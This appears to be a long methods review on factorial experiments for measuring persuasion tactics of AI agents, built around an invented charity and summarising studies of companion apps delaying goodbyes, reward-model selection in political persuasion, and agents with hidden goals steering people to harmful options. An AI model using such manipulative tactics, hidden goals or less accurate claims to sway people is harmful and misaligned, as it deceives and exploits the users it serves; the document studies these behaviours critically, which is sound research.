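In the factorial experiment, the charity estimates each main effect by comparing 800 people with 800 others, so the variance of the estimate is σ²/800 + σ²/800 = σ²/400, half as large as in the design with four groups. When about half of all people donate, σ is 0.5, and the standard error is 2.5 percentage points instead of 3.5.

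The factorial experiment is more precise than one with a separate group for each tactic because it uses every participant in every comparison. Someone whose request includes guilt and the deadline but not the matching offer helps to measure the first two and serves as a control for the third. With separate groups, someone in the deadline group provides no information about guilt.

The factorial experiment's advantage grows with the number of tactics. For k tactics and N people, the variance of each tactic's estimated effect is 2(k + 1)σ²/N with one group per tactic plus a control, and 4σ²/N in the factorial experiment. The ratio is (k + 1)/2, which is 2 for three tactics and 4 for seven. The simpler design improves a little if the control group is larger than the others, since every comparison uses it. With three tactics, the best allocation reduces the ratio from 2 to about 1.87.

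However, the two designs measure the same thing only if the tactics don't interact. In the table, the design with one group per tactic estimates the effect of guilt by itself, which is 10 points, while the main effect in the factorial experiment is 5 points. To estimate the effect of guilt by itself from the factorial experiment, the charity can compare just the two groups in the first row, with 200 people each, but the variance is then σ²/100, twice that of the simpler design. Statisticians call the effect of one treatment with the others held at fixed settings a simple effect. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) advises researchers to consider whether they are asking about main effects or simple effects before they choose a design.

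### Why interactions are harder to measure

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the random error of four averages. In the charity's experiment, each average comes from 400 people, so the variance of the estimate is 4 × σ²/400 = σ²/100, four times that of a main effect, and the standard error is 5 points. The interaction of −8 points between guilt and the matching offer has a 95% confidence interval from about −18 to +2. Although it is larger in size than the main effect of guilt, the charity can't rule out that it arose by chance.

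Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which makes them even harder to detect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers an interaction half as large as the main effect. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting that interaction. When it did detect the interaction, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true size. A significant interaction in a small experiment is therefore likely to be overestimated.

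Small factorial experiments are fairly common. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), participants talked for three minutes to one of eight chatbots that asked for a donation. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or not, in every combination. Each of the four emotional chatbots talked to 44 to 46 people. With eight groups of 45, the standard error for a yes-or-no outcome is about 5 percentage points for a main effect and 10.5 for an interaction, so the experiment could detect only a very large interaction.

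Some guides nevertheless tell researchers that interactions are as easy to detect as main effects. Thomas Lumley's *Most multifactor interventions have interactions* (2020) traces the confusion to the common practice of recording each treatment as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. A regression then gives every coefficient the same standard error, so coefficients of the same size are equally easy to detect. But a main effect's coefficient is half the effect, while an interaction's coefficient is a quarter of the difference of differences. In the charity's data the coefficients are 2.5 for guilt and −2 for its interaction with the matching offer, each with a standard error of 1.25. The interaction is 1.6 standard errors from zero on either scale, so the choice of scale doesn't change the test.

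The scale does change the coefficient the software reports for guilt itself. If the charity records the treatments as 1 and 0 and includes all the interactions, the coefficient is 10 points, the effect of guilt when the other tactics are absent. If it uses +1 and −1, the coefficient is half the average effect, which is 5 points. A reader who sees only "effect of guilt" in a results table can't tell which effect is meant.

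### When an average is the wrong answer

Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, criticise economists for leaving interactions out of their analyses. Of 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017, 19 left them out. When the three put the interactions back, more than half of those studies' results lost statistical significance. They accept that leaving interactions out makes an analysis more sensitive when the interactions are zero, but warn that it leads to wrong conclusions when they aren't.

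The loss of significance doesn't by itself show that the original findings were false. In the charity's experiment, including every interaction, with the treatments recorded as 1 and 0, doubles the standard error for guilt from 2.5 to 5 points, because the estimate then depends on two groups of 200. Many real effects would lose significance if their standard errors doubled. The criticism is strongest when a study presents an average as the effect of adopting one treatment alone. If the charity reported that guilt adds 5 points, it would mislead both a fundraiser who used only guilt and one who added guilt to a matching offer.

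The number the charity needs depends on how its agent will use the tactic. An equal average treats a matching offer and a deadline as if each appeared in half of all requests, because the experiment was built that way. Conjoint experiments, in which participants choose between descriptions that vary in many respects at once, offer a more flexible average. For example, researchers might show people pairs of charities that differ at random in size, cause and overhead costs, and ask which they would support. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the average marginal component effect, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014, as the change in the probability of being chosen when one feature changes, averaged over the joint distribution of the others. That distribution does not have to be half and half.

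If the agent includes a matching offer in 30% of its requests and a deadline in 10%, independently of each other, the charity can weight the four rows of its table accordingly:

0.63 × 10 + 0.27 × 2 + 0.07 × 8 + 0.03 × 0 = 7.4 points

This is the average effect of adding guilt to requests with the agent's usual mix of other tactics. Its standard error is about 3.4 points, larger than the 2.5 for the equally weighted average, because one row gets most of the weight.

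Conjoint experiments usually ask each participant to make several choices, so they assume that one choice doesn't affect the next. That assumption probably fails for tactics such as guilt. Someone who has just read that a child will go hungry may well feel worse, or more suspicious, when the next request arrives, so the charity should send each person only one request.

### Testing more tactics with fewer groups

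Each extra tactic doubles the number of groups, so five tactics need 32 and ten need 1,024. The number of people needed to measure the main effects stays about the same, because researchers still measure each one by comparing half of the participants with the other half. A computer that assembles requests from ready-made sentences can produce 32 versions almost as easily as eight. Extra groups cost much more when each one needs its own staff or materials, and researchers then often leave some groups out, which is called a fractional factorial design.

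Suppose the charity keeps only four of its eight groups, with 400 people in each: guilt alone (50%), the matching offer alone (52%), the deadline alone (41%) and all three together (55%). Every tactic is still on in two groups and off in two. For the deadline, the comparison is

(41 + 55) / 2 − (50 + 52) / 2 = −3 points

In the full experiment, the main effect of the deadline was +1 point. These four groups give a different result because the deadline is on exactly when guilt and the matching offer are both on or both off. Comparing the groups with and without the deadline therefore measures the deadline's main effect plus half the interaction between the other two tactics: 1 + (−8)/2 = −3. No analysis of the four groups can separate the main effect from the interaction.

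If the charity had kept the other half of the design (no tactics and the three pairs), it would have estimated the deadline's effect as 1 − (−8)/2 = +5 points. The deadline would then have looked as useful as guilt instead of harmful, as it did in the half the charity kept.

With more tactics, researchers can choose the groups so that the effects are mixed together less. Five tactics have five main effects and ten two-way interactions. Sixteen of the 32 possible groups, properly chosen, allow 15 independent comparisons, which is just enough to estimate all these effects if interactions among three or more tactics are negligible. Lumley suggests that 16 groups are also enough for six tactics, but six tactics have 21 main effects and two-way interactions in total, so some of the interactions would share a comparison.

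Project Quit, an online programme to help people stop smoking, used a 16-group design of this kind to screen five components of its messages. It enrolled 1,866 smokers in Seattle and Detroit, all of whom also received nicotine patches. *The Effectiveness of Web-Based Tailored Smoking Cessation Interventions on the Quitting Process* (Chakraborty, Maiti and Strecher, 2018) reports that only a success story closely tailored to the reader and a friendly, signed message from the health provider's team significantly affected whether people had stopped smoking. The researchers had expected these two components to be the strongest.

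Chakraborty and colleagues then found that the story's effect on the number of quit attempts depended on education. Among people educated beyond high school, the closely tailored story reduced attempts by 13.5%. Among everyone else it raised them by 4.8%, with a confidence interval from −10% to +20%. They conclude that tailored stories suit less educated smokers, but the evidence is clearer that the stories discouraged more educated ones. The analysis covered only the 792 people who answered the question and used no other help to quit. The messages may have influenced who used other help, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

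Project Quit followed the multiphase optimisation strategy, which the methodologist Linda Collins helped to develop. Health researchers use it to test the components of a programme before testing the whole package. *Integrating implementation science and intervention optimization* (Guastaferro, Moucheraud and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a team tests four ways of getting clinics to adopt an anti-smoking programme, having decided beforehand to limit the staff time required. The best combination reaches 100% adoption but needs three supervision visits, so the team picks one that needs a single visit and reaches 75%.

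The charity could likewise look for the request that raises the most donations without using guilt. In its table, the matching offer with the deadline reaches 55%, the same as all three tactics together. Guilt has a main effect of 5 points, so a charity that looked only at main effects would have kept it. Guastaferro and colleagues also advise choosing by expected results and costs instead of keeping whatever is statistically significant.

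Researchers can also cross tactics with other features of an agent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomised both how a model had been trained and which of eight strategies it used.

### A chatbot's questions and its stated identity

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, ran a factorial experiment on tactics from the PersuasionForGood list. Their chatbot asked 790 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to give part of their $2 payment to Save the Children. Half saw the name "Jessie" before each of its messages, and the other half saw "Jessie (bot)". The chatbot opened the conversation with personal questions, non-personal questions, both, or neither. The experiment therefore varied three things, the name and the two kinds of question, in a 2 × 2 × 2 design like the charity's, with about 100 people in each group.

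To keep everything else the same, the researchers fixed the wording of the questions and the order of the chatbot's later appeals, which started with credibility and ended with personal stories. The wording of those appeals came from human persuaders in the PersuasionForGood conversations.

Overall, 45% of participants donated, compared with 54% when people did the persuading. The groups that got no questions donated slightly more often than the others, but the difference was not significant. The questions may still have had an effect. The difference between everyone who got personal questions and everyone who didn't has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 5 points. Comparing the personal-questions groups with only the no-questions groups, about 200 people each, raises the standard error to 5 points.

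The treatments also don't quite match the tactics on the list. Wang and colleagues give "Have you donated to charity before?" as an example of a personal question, but Shi and colleagues used it as a non-personal one. One of Shi and colleagues' two personal questions asked whether people knew about the dangers children face in conflict zones, which also works as an emotional appeal. People who got no questions received the request for money sooner, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the delay.

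The "(bot)" label hardly affected whether people thought they were talking to a human. Of those who saw it, 36.1% thought so, compared with 34.3% of those who didn't. Shi and colleagues therefore analysed the results by what people thought they were talking to, not by whether they saw the label. The paper reports as its main findings that people who thought they were talking to a human had about 1.55 times the odds of donating, and that personal questions seemed to work better on them.

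But the researchers didn't randomise this belief. They asked about it after the conversation, so, as with guilt in the transcripts, the causation could run in either direction. People who had already decided to give may have been more likely to think a person had written the messages.

Shi and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the people who believed the name they saw, and among them the "(bot)" label seemed to reduce donations. But this restriction removed about two-thirds of the people who saw "Jessie" and about one-third of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", so the remaining groups were no longer comparable. It also turned the test of the label back into a comparison between people who thought they were talking to a human and people who thought they were talking to a bot. Dividing the label's effect on donations by its effect on belief can't correct the data either, because the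 label changed belief by less than 2 points, and in the wrong direction. A new experiment would need a label that people believe.

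## What have experiments with people found about single tactics?

Few researchers have crossed several tactics in one experiment, as the invented charity plans to do. Most have tested one tactic per group of participants, or told a language model which tactics to use or avoid. The most consistent finding is that facts and evidence seem to change political opinions more than stories or moral appeals do. Findings about guilt are inconsistent, and there is hardly any evidence about deadlines.

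### Messages that delay a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversations with an artificial friend or partner. Many earn more when users stay longer, because they sell advertising, subscriptions or extras. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. Their project is close to the charity's plan because they named tactics found in transcripts and then ran a randomised test on people.

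The researchers first checked whether chatbot users say goodbye. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. They then collected 200 replies to a farewell from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, with high agreement (an alpha of at least 0.91 for every app). Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app, used none.

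In the experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five messages based on those from the apps, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. De Freitas and colleagues did not test the rarest tactic, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

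| Jessie's reply | Further messages sent | Further seconds in the chat | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook: there is "one more thing" to say before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: Jessie grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: Jessie complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
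| Neglect: Jessie exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and imagined using the app. The plain goodbye in this experiment was curter ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have annoyed some readers and made the other messages look less harmful by comparison.

All five messages kept people in the chat longer than the plain goodbye did. According to the paper, they produced up to 14 times as many further messages, but the multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone replies to a plain goodbye. The curiosity hook also has an advantage because people have to reply to hear the "one more thing". A fairer control message would also invite a reply, for example by asking whether the person enjoyed the chat. Comparing against it would show how much of the increase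 comes from curiosity and how much from leaving the conversation open.

The researchers coded 250 conversations in which participants had answered one of the five messages. In 75.4% of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave, so a reply often didn't mean a change of mind. Many replied only to be polite. Everyone who answered the hook showed curiosity, while about a third of those who answered the restraint message objected to it. Jessie also kept talking after the assigned message, and in at least one conversation begged again, so the counts include the effects of those later messages.

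The tactics the apps used most were not the most effective. Premature exit made up 34% of the manipulative replies but ranked fourth of the five tactics in the experiment, while the hook made up only 16% and ranked first.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, varied both whether the hook was used and whether the earlier conversation lasted 5 or 15 minutes. The hook worked equally well after both lengths. If times in the chat varied as much as in the first experiment, the estimated difference in the hook's effect between the two lengths had a margin of error of about 18 seconds, compared with an overall effect of around 80 seconds. An acquaintance longer than 15 minutes could still matter.

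The experiment tested only one wording of each of the five tactics, so differences in effect could come from the wording rather than the tactic. We also don't know how the apps came to use these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that they could come from optimising the model, from developers' instructions or from side effects of fine-tuning. On Character.ai, the users who create the characters may have written the behaviour into them. The study codes the tactics, turns them into treatments and tests them in a randomised experiment, but it can't link any of them to training.

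### Selecting replies that change people's minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately made language models more persuasive and then examined how their messages changed. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then talked to a model that tried to change their view. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues.

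The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, this "reward model" scored at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the highest-scoring one. Like a simulated user, the reward model predicts a person's reaction, though it doesn't speak. But it learned from real people's opinions, and the team tested the selected replies on new participants.

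Selecting replies in this way made two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching that of a much larger commercial model. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

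Selection helped commercial models less, by 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model had less to choose from.

Models that selected replies also made more factual claims, by 1.15 per conversation for the open models. The charity would look for the same kind of change when it compares transcripts from before and after training, but it would code many tactics rather than the one feature the researchers chose to count.

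### Telling a model which tactic to use

In the same experiments, a computer randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven told the model to:

- give facts and evidence;
- ask about the person's views and listen before arguing (deep canvassing);
- tell stories;
- show that other people agree;
- connect the issue to the person's moral values (moral reframing);
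- use the rhetoric of debates in the British Parliament;
- choose freely among all of these approaches.

Models told to give facts moved opinions by 10.60 points compared with the control group, and models with the basic instruction moved them by 8.34 points. In a direct comparison, the facts instruction was 2.29 points better than the basic one (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best instruction was 1.37 points better than the basic one. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were significantly worse than the basic instruction.

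The computer assigned the instructions at random, so reverse causation can't explain these differences. But a model told to use a tactic may not use it well. The poor result for moral reframing could mean that appeals to moral values persuade people less, or that the models are bad at making them.

It could also mean that the instruction displaced something more useful, since a model that uses its turns to ask about a person's views has fewer left to present evidence.

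### Do facts explain the gains?

Hackenburg and colleagues think that checkable factual claims explain much of the difference. They used GPT-4o to count these claims in the conversations, and its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims also changed opinions more, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the randomised conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

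The experiments randomised instructions, models and training, but not the number of claims. Telling a model to use facts may also make it write longer, more specific or more confident replies, and any of these could change minds. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions is also imprecisely estimated, at 0.76 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

At 0.30 points per claim, the 1.15 claims added by selecting replies would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, or 15%. The reward model must therefore have selected for other features too, unless its extra claims were unusually persuasive. Coding the selected and unselected replies for other tactics would help to identify those features.

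An experimenter could test the effect of the claims themselves by writing versions of one argument with two, five or ten facts and keeping their length and tone similar. The charity could do this with its own request by adding true statements about what a donation buys.

### More facts, but less accurate ones

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Selecting replies lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points in the open models. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to give facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

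These results do not show that false claims persuade people better. A version of Llama-3.1-405B told to use invented information was 0.73 points less persuasive than a version told to give facts, a gap that could be due to chance. However, the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an advantage for lying. Across the randomised conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

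The drop in accuracy matters to a developer who rewards an agent only for influence. A simulated donor that can't check claims would give the charity's agent no reason to keep them accurate. The charity would have to fact-check its agent's messages separately, as PersuaBot does, before using them as treatments.

### Taking a tactic away

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US presidential election. Their preferences shifted towards the model's candidate by roughly 3 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers first coded the model's messages for 27 tactics and found that polite, factual messages that responded to the person's own arguments were associated with larger shifts.

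In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee objected that this analysis was only correlational, because it relied on observing tactics in conversations, and asked for an experiment that randomised the instructions. Two other referees pointed out that the instructions had told the models to be respectful and to rely on facts, so finding that the models were polite and factual might show only that they had followed instructions.

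In response, the researchers ran two more experiments, during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They used a "knock-out" design, in which some participants talked to a model that was forbidden to use a particular tactic. The charity would run the same test when it bans guilt, but on simulated donors instead of people.

In both countries, a model that couldn't use facts and evidence was significantly less persuasive. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the model's persuasive power fell by more than half. The model mostly told stories instead, so the drop measures how much better its usual arguments worked than arguments based largely on stories.

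One referee doubted that the ban removed only facts. The instruction also forbade rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking and any strategy based on reasons. The model had to discuss the candidate's qualifications and policies but avoid specific facts about them. The referee found this confusing and asked for examples of the model's output, then accepted the next revision. Because the ban covered more than facts, the experiment shows that reasons and evidence together matter, but not how much of the effect comes from facts.

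Another ban tested whether the model needs to adapt its message to the person. In the American transcripts, replies that responded to the person's own concerns were strongly associated with persuasion, but forbidding the model to personalise its arguments in Poland made no significant difference. The American association may not have been causal. But personalisation was not strongly associated with persuasion in the Canadian or Polish transcripts, so it may have mattered only in the US. Settling this would require testing the ban in an American election.

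To test whether the results depended on the detailed instructions, the researchers had some Polish participants talk to a model told only to change the person's preference. It was 1.82 points less persuasive than the model with detailed instructions, with a confidence interval from 6.31 points less to 2.68 points more. It used much the same tactics, including arguing with facts, but told fewer stories.

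In all three countries, the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. The pro-Trump model made more inaccurate claims than the pro-Harris model but was no more persuasive. This agrees with the results for the invented-information version of Llama, although neither comparison randomised accuracy on its own.

### Agents with and without a list of tactics

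Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a model manipulates people better when it has a list of tactics. They assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o:

- a neutral assistant with instructions to help the user;
- a manipulative agent with a hidden goal of steering the user towards a harmful option;
- an agent with the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

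Each participant considered three invented situations, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. For each one, they rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers invented the situations and screened out people with physical or mental health conditions to avoid causing harm.

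| Agent | Switched to a harmful option, purchases | Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different purchase figures, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden goal, but the pattern is the same. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough and that the list added hardly anything.

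The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the list. Its 233 people were split among six groups, so each group had about 39 people and 117 decisions. The margin of error for the difference between the two manipulative agents is about 13 percentage points for purchases, and larger if the same person's decisions tend to be similar. The list may also have affected how people rated the options. Relative to the neutral agent, the agent with the list shifted ratings more than the other manipulative agent did for purchases, and less for emotional problems.

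The two manipulative agents may also have used much the same tactics, for example by flattering and distracting people equally often. GPT-4o's training data includes a lot of writing about persuasion, and both agents were told to consider the person's beliefs and weaknesses before choosing a strategy. The researchers report which tactics the agent with the list used, but not which ones the other agent used.

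Having the list may have made the agent easier to detect. After the purchase conversations, 28.9% of the people who talked to it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the agent with only a hidden goal and none for the neutral agent. Still, 78.9% found it helpful.

The agent with the list used pleasant tactics more often than unpleasant ones. In conversations about emotional problems, 45.8% of its replies tried to make the person feel good and 5.1% used guilt. In those about purchases, the figures were 29.8% and 2.4%. Urgency appeared in 3.0% of its replies about purchases and almost never in those about emotional problems. These figures show which tactics GPT-4o used, which may not be the ones that would have worked best.

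### Asking a model to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues also compared two versions of a model with the same hidden goal. They told one to use specific manipulative cues and gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The table shows the results for public policy, the only topic for which they counted cues. The percentages of participants come from the paper's counts.

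| | Read one-sided cards | Model with a goal | Model told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Moved much further in the direction they already leaned | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave up some of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The model that had to use cues used them more than three times as often, but it was not significantly more persuasive on any of the four outcomes.

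The instruction to use cues seemed to help in a few cases on health and finance. Three topics and four outcomes give 12 comparisons between the two versions of the model. The model told to use cues did better by a statistically significant margin in three of them, one on finance and two on health. In the other nine, its results were about the same or slightly better.

We can't tell whether the cues caused these gains, because the researchers didn't count cues in the health and finance conversations. The two versions also differed in the instruction about deception, so the model told to use cues may have made more false claims.

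Akbulut and colleagues then checked which cues correlated with changes in belief or behaviour. Appeals to guilt and fear correlated negatively with these changes. Othering (blaming or disparaging a group) and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the listener correlated positively.

These correlations still need to be tested in an experiment. The model may have turned to guilt and fear when people resisted, as human fundraisers seem to do. The researchers also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

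The labels are also uncertain. The language model that assigned them was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, its agreement with experts was low (an alpha of 0.15).

Transcripts from simulated users can also lead developers to overestimate how often people will meet manipulative cues. Both versions of the model used these cues more than twice as often with participants played by a language model as with real people. The version told to use cues included them in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants and 30.3% of its replies to people. For the version given only a goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because some simulated participants resisted strongly and the researchers could use more aggressive instructions when no real person was involved.

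### Where the results agree and where they clash

The evidence is strongest for facts and reasons, because two kinds of experiment gave consistent results. Telling models to use facts made them more persuasive in Britain, and forbidding facts and reasons made them less persuasive in Canada and Poland. The two teams are not fully independent, because David Rand (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) and Hause Lin are authors of both papers. Both teams also measured political opinions, so facts may do less for a charity appeal, where most people already agree that hungry children need food.

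Akbulut and colleagues' health results are compatible with the idea that information matters. People who read the cards, with one-sided reviews of food supplements, were more likely to become firmer in their initial preference than people who talked to the model given only a goal.

The results on guilt seem contradictory. Jessie's claim to exist only for the user kept people chatting, but guilt was associated with fewer donations in the PersuasionForGood conversations that Petrova, Sokol and State recoded, and with less belief change in Akbulut and colleagues' data. Three differences could explain the conflict.

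People sent Jessie more messages, but most still said they wanted to leave, so people can reply to a plea without agreeing to it. Also, only the experiment with Jessie assigned its messages at random, so the negative links for guilt may reflect reverse causation.

Jessie's plea is also a different kind of guilt appeal from the charity's sentence, because it is about the chatbot's own feelings rather than a hungry child. Participants' ratings of how guilty they felt did not explain the extra messages, so the plea may not have worked by making people feel guilty. None of these experiments randomised a guilt appeal about a third person and measured donations, so the charity would have to test that itself.

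There is less evidence about urgency. Sabour and colleagues' agent used it in a few replies, and Akbulut and colleagues included false urgency among their eight cues, but neither study assigned it as a separate treatment. The curiosity hook, which De Freitas and colleagues call "fear of missing out", withholds information but sets no time limit, so its success is little evidence of whether a deadline would raise donations. None of the five studies tested the charity's matching offer separately.

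### Why the effects differ so much

The size of the experiments explains part of the disagreement about whether tactics matter. Three studies compared models given more guidance on how to persuade with models given less.

| Comparison | Estimated advantage of the extra guidance | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Facts instruction against basic instruction (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 2.3 points of opinion | ±0.5 |
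| Detailed instructions against none, Poland (Lin and colleagues) | 1.8 points of opinion | ±4.5 |
| List of tactics against none, purchases (Sabour and colleagues) | −1.8 percentage points of decisions | about ±13 |

Only the British experiments were large enough to detect an advantage of about 2 points. The other two could have missed it, so their results don't conflict with the British result. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues may not conflict with it either, because they could have missed differences smaller than about 2 points.

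The measured effect of a tactic also depends on whether the model already uses it. Instructing a model to use facts increased its persuasive effect by about a quarter, while banning facts and reasons reduced it by more than half. The two figures come from different models and countries, but we would expect a gap in this direction if models argue with facts by default, because an instruction then adds only a few more facts, while a ban removes all of them. Similarly, the charity would underestimate the effect of its matching offer if it told an agent that already makes the offer to make it more often. It would learn more by comparing requests with and without the offer.

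Some outcomes are also easier to change than others. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, the share of people who changed sides was 14 to 18 percentage points higher after talking to a model than after reading cards. The share who gave up some of their bonus was only about 3 points higher, which was not statistically significant. People give up even less by typing another message to Jessie than by changing an opinion. The charity therefore can't use results for replies or opinions to predict how much money a tactic will raise.

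Participants' expectations also differed. According to Nature Asia (2025), people in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Sabour and colleagues told participants that the study was about personalised help with decisions, and most people found even the manipulative agents helpful. A tactic that works on someone who expects honest advice may fail on someone who expects a sales pitch. Donors who contact a fundraising agent know that it wants their money, so they are more like the voters in this respect.

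## What is lost when a tactic is taken out of its conversation?

The invented charity's experiment randomly chooses which donors read the guilt sentence, but the agent chooses its tactic based on what a donor has written. If the agent's influence depends on when, on whom and in what order it uses its tactics, the charity could test all three tactics separately, find that none raises donations, and wrongly conclude that the agent can't influence people.

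Some agents learn little besides which tactic to pick at each turn. The agent that Zeng and colleagues trained learned only that, and an experiment on single sentences would not test this skill.

### Three tactics that work only when well chosen

Suppose each of the charity's donors raises one of three equally common objections, and 40% give when no tactic is used. Each tactic raises that figure by 20 points among donors whose objection it answers and lowers it by 10 points among the others, who find it irrelevant or pushy.

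| Donor's objection | No tactic | Guilt | Matching offer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It isn't my responsibility" | 40% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| "My dollar won't change anything" | 40% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| "I'll do it another day" | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| All donors | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Every tactic has an average effect of zero. If the effects add up when a request uses more than one tactic, the factorial experiment shows no effect either. For example, guilt and the matching offer together lead to donations from 50%, 50% and 20% of the three groups, an average of 40%. All eight requests average 40%, so every main effect and every interaction is zero. But an agent that notices a donor's objection and answers it with the right tactic gets 60% of donors to give.

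The charity could find the pattern by recording each person's objection before it randomises the tactics, then analysing the three groups separately. With 1,600 people, the standard error of guilt's effect within one group would be about 4 points, so a 20-point effect would be easy to detect. But the charity would have to know that the objection matters. A neural network may respond to something that nobody thought to record, such as how long the donor took to reply.

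Order can matter in a similar way. The agent may have to ask "What's holding you back?" before it can tell which objection a donor has. The question raises no money on its own, so it would look useless in an experiment that tests tactics one at a time. But without it, the agent would have to guess the objection, and its donation rate would fall back to 40%.

### What a conversation adds to a message

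Experiments with people show that conversations can persuade more than single messages, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the model adapting to the person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the model. The conversation changed opinions 41% more than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, so the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so they also gave people more facts and more time to think.

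*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) compares static text with a chatbot under tighter control. The chatbot must cover a set list of facts, at most one per turn, and participants can end the session only when it has covered them all. If an essay contains the same facts, a difference between the two formats can't come from one giving more information.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how persuasive language models were compared with humans. That gap did not differ significantly between eight studies that used single messages and four that used conversations. This doesn't contradict the British experiments, because the gap stays the same if conversation helps both equally.

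Direct tests of adaptation have found little benefit. Argyle and colleagues saw no clear gain from tailoring a message to the reader, and in Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, forbidding a model to personalise its arguments made no significant difference. In Ju and colleagues' study, however, trained models that chose their own strategies persuaded more often than models told to use the best single strategy. The listeners were language models, though, and because the training rewarded whole messages, the gain may come partly from better writing.

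### How much does a language model adapt?

If an agent treats everyone alike, testing its tactics separately loses little. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how far OpenAI's reasoning model o3 adapts to the person it is persuading. A persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The target valued some outcomes and disliked others, and would choose a different proposal after seeing every fact. The persuader therefore had to pick the facts that suited the target's values and knowledge.

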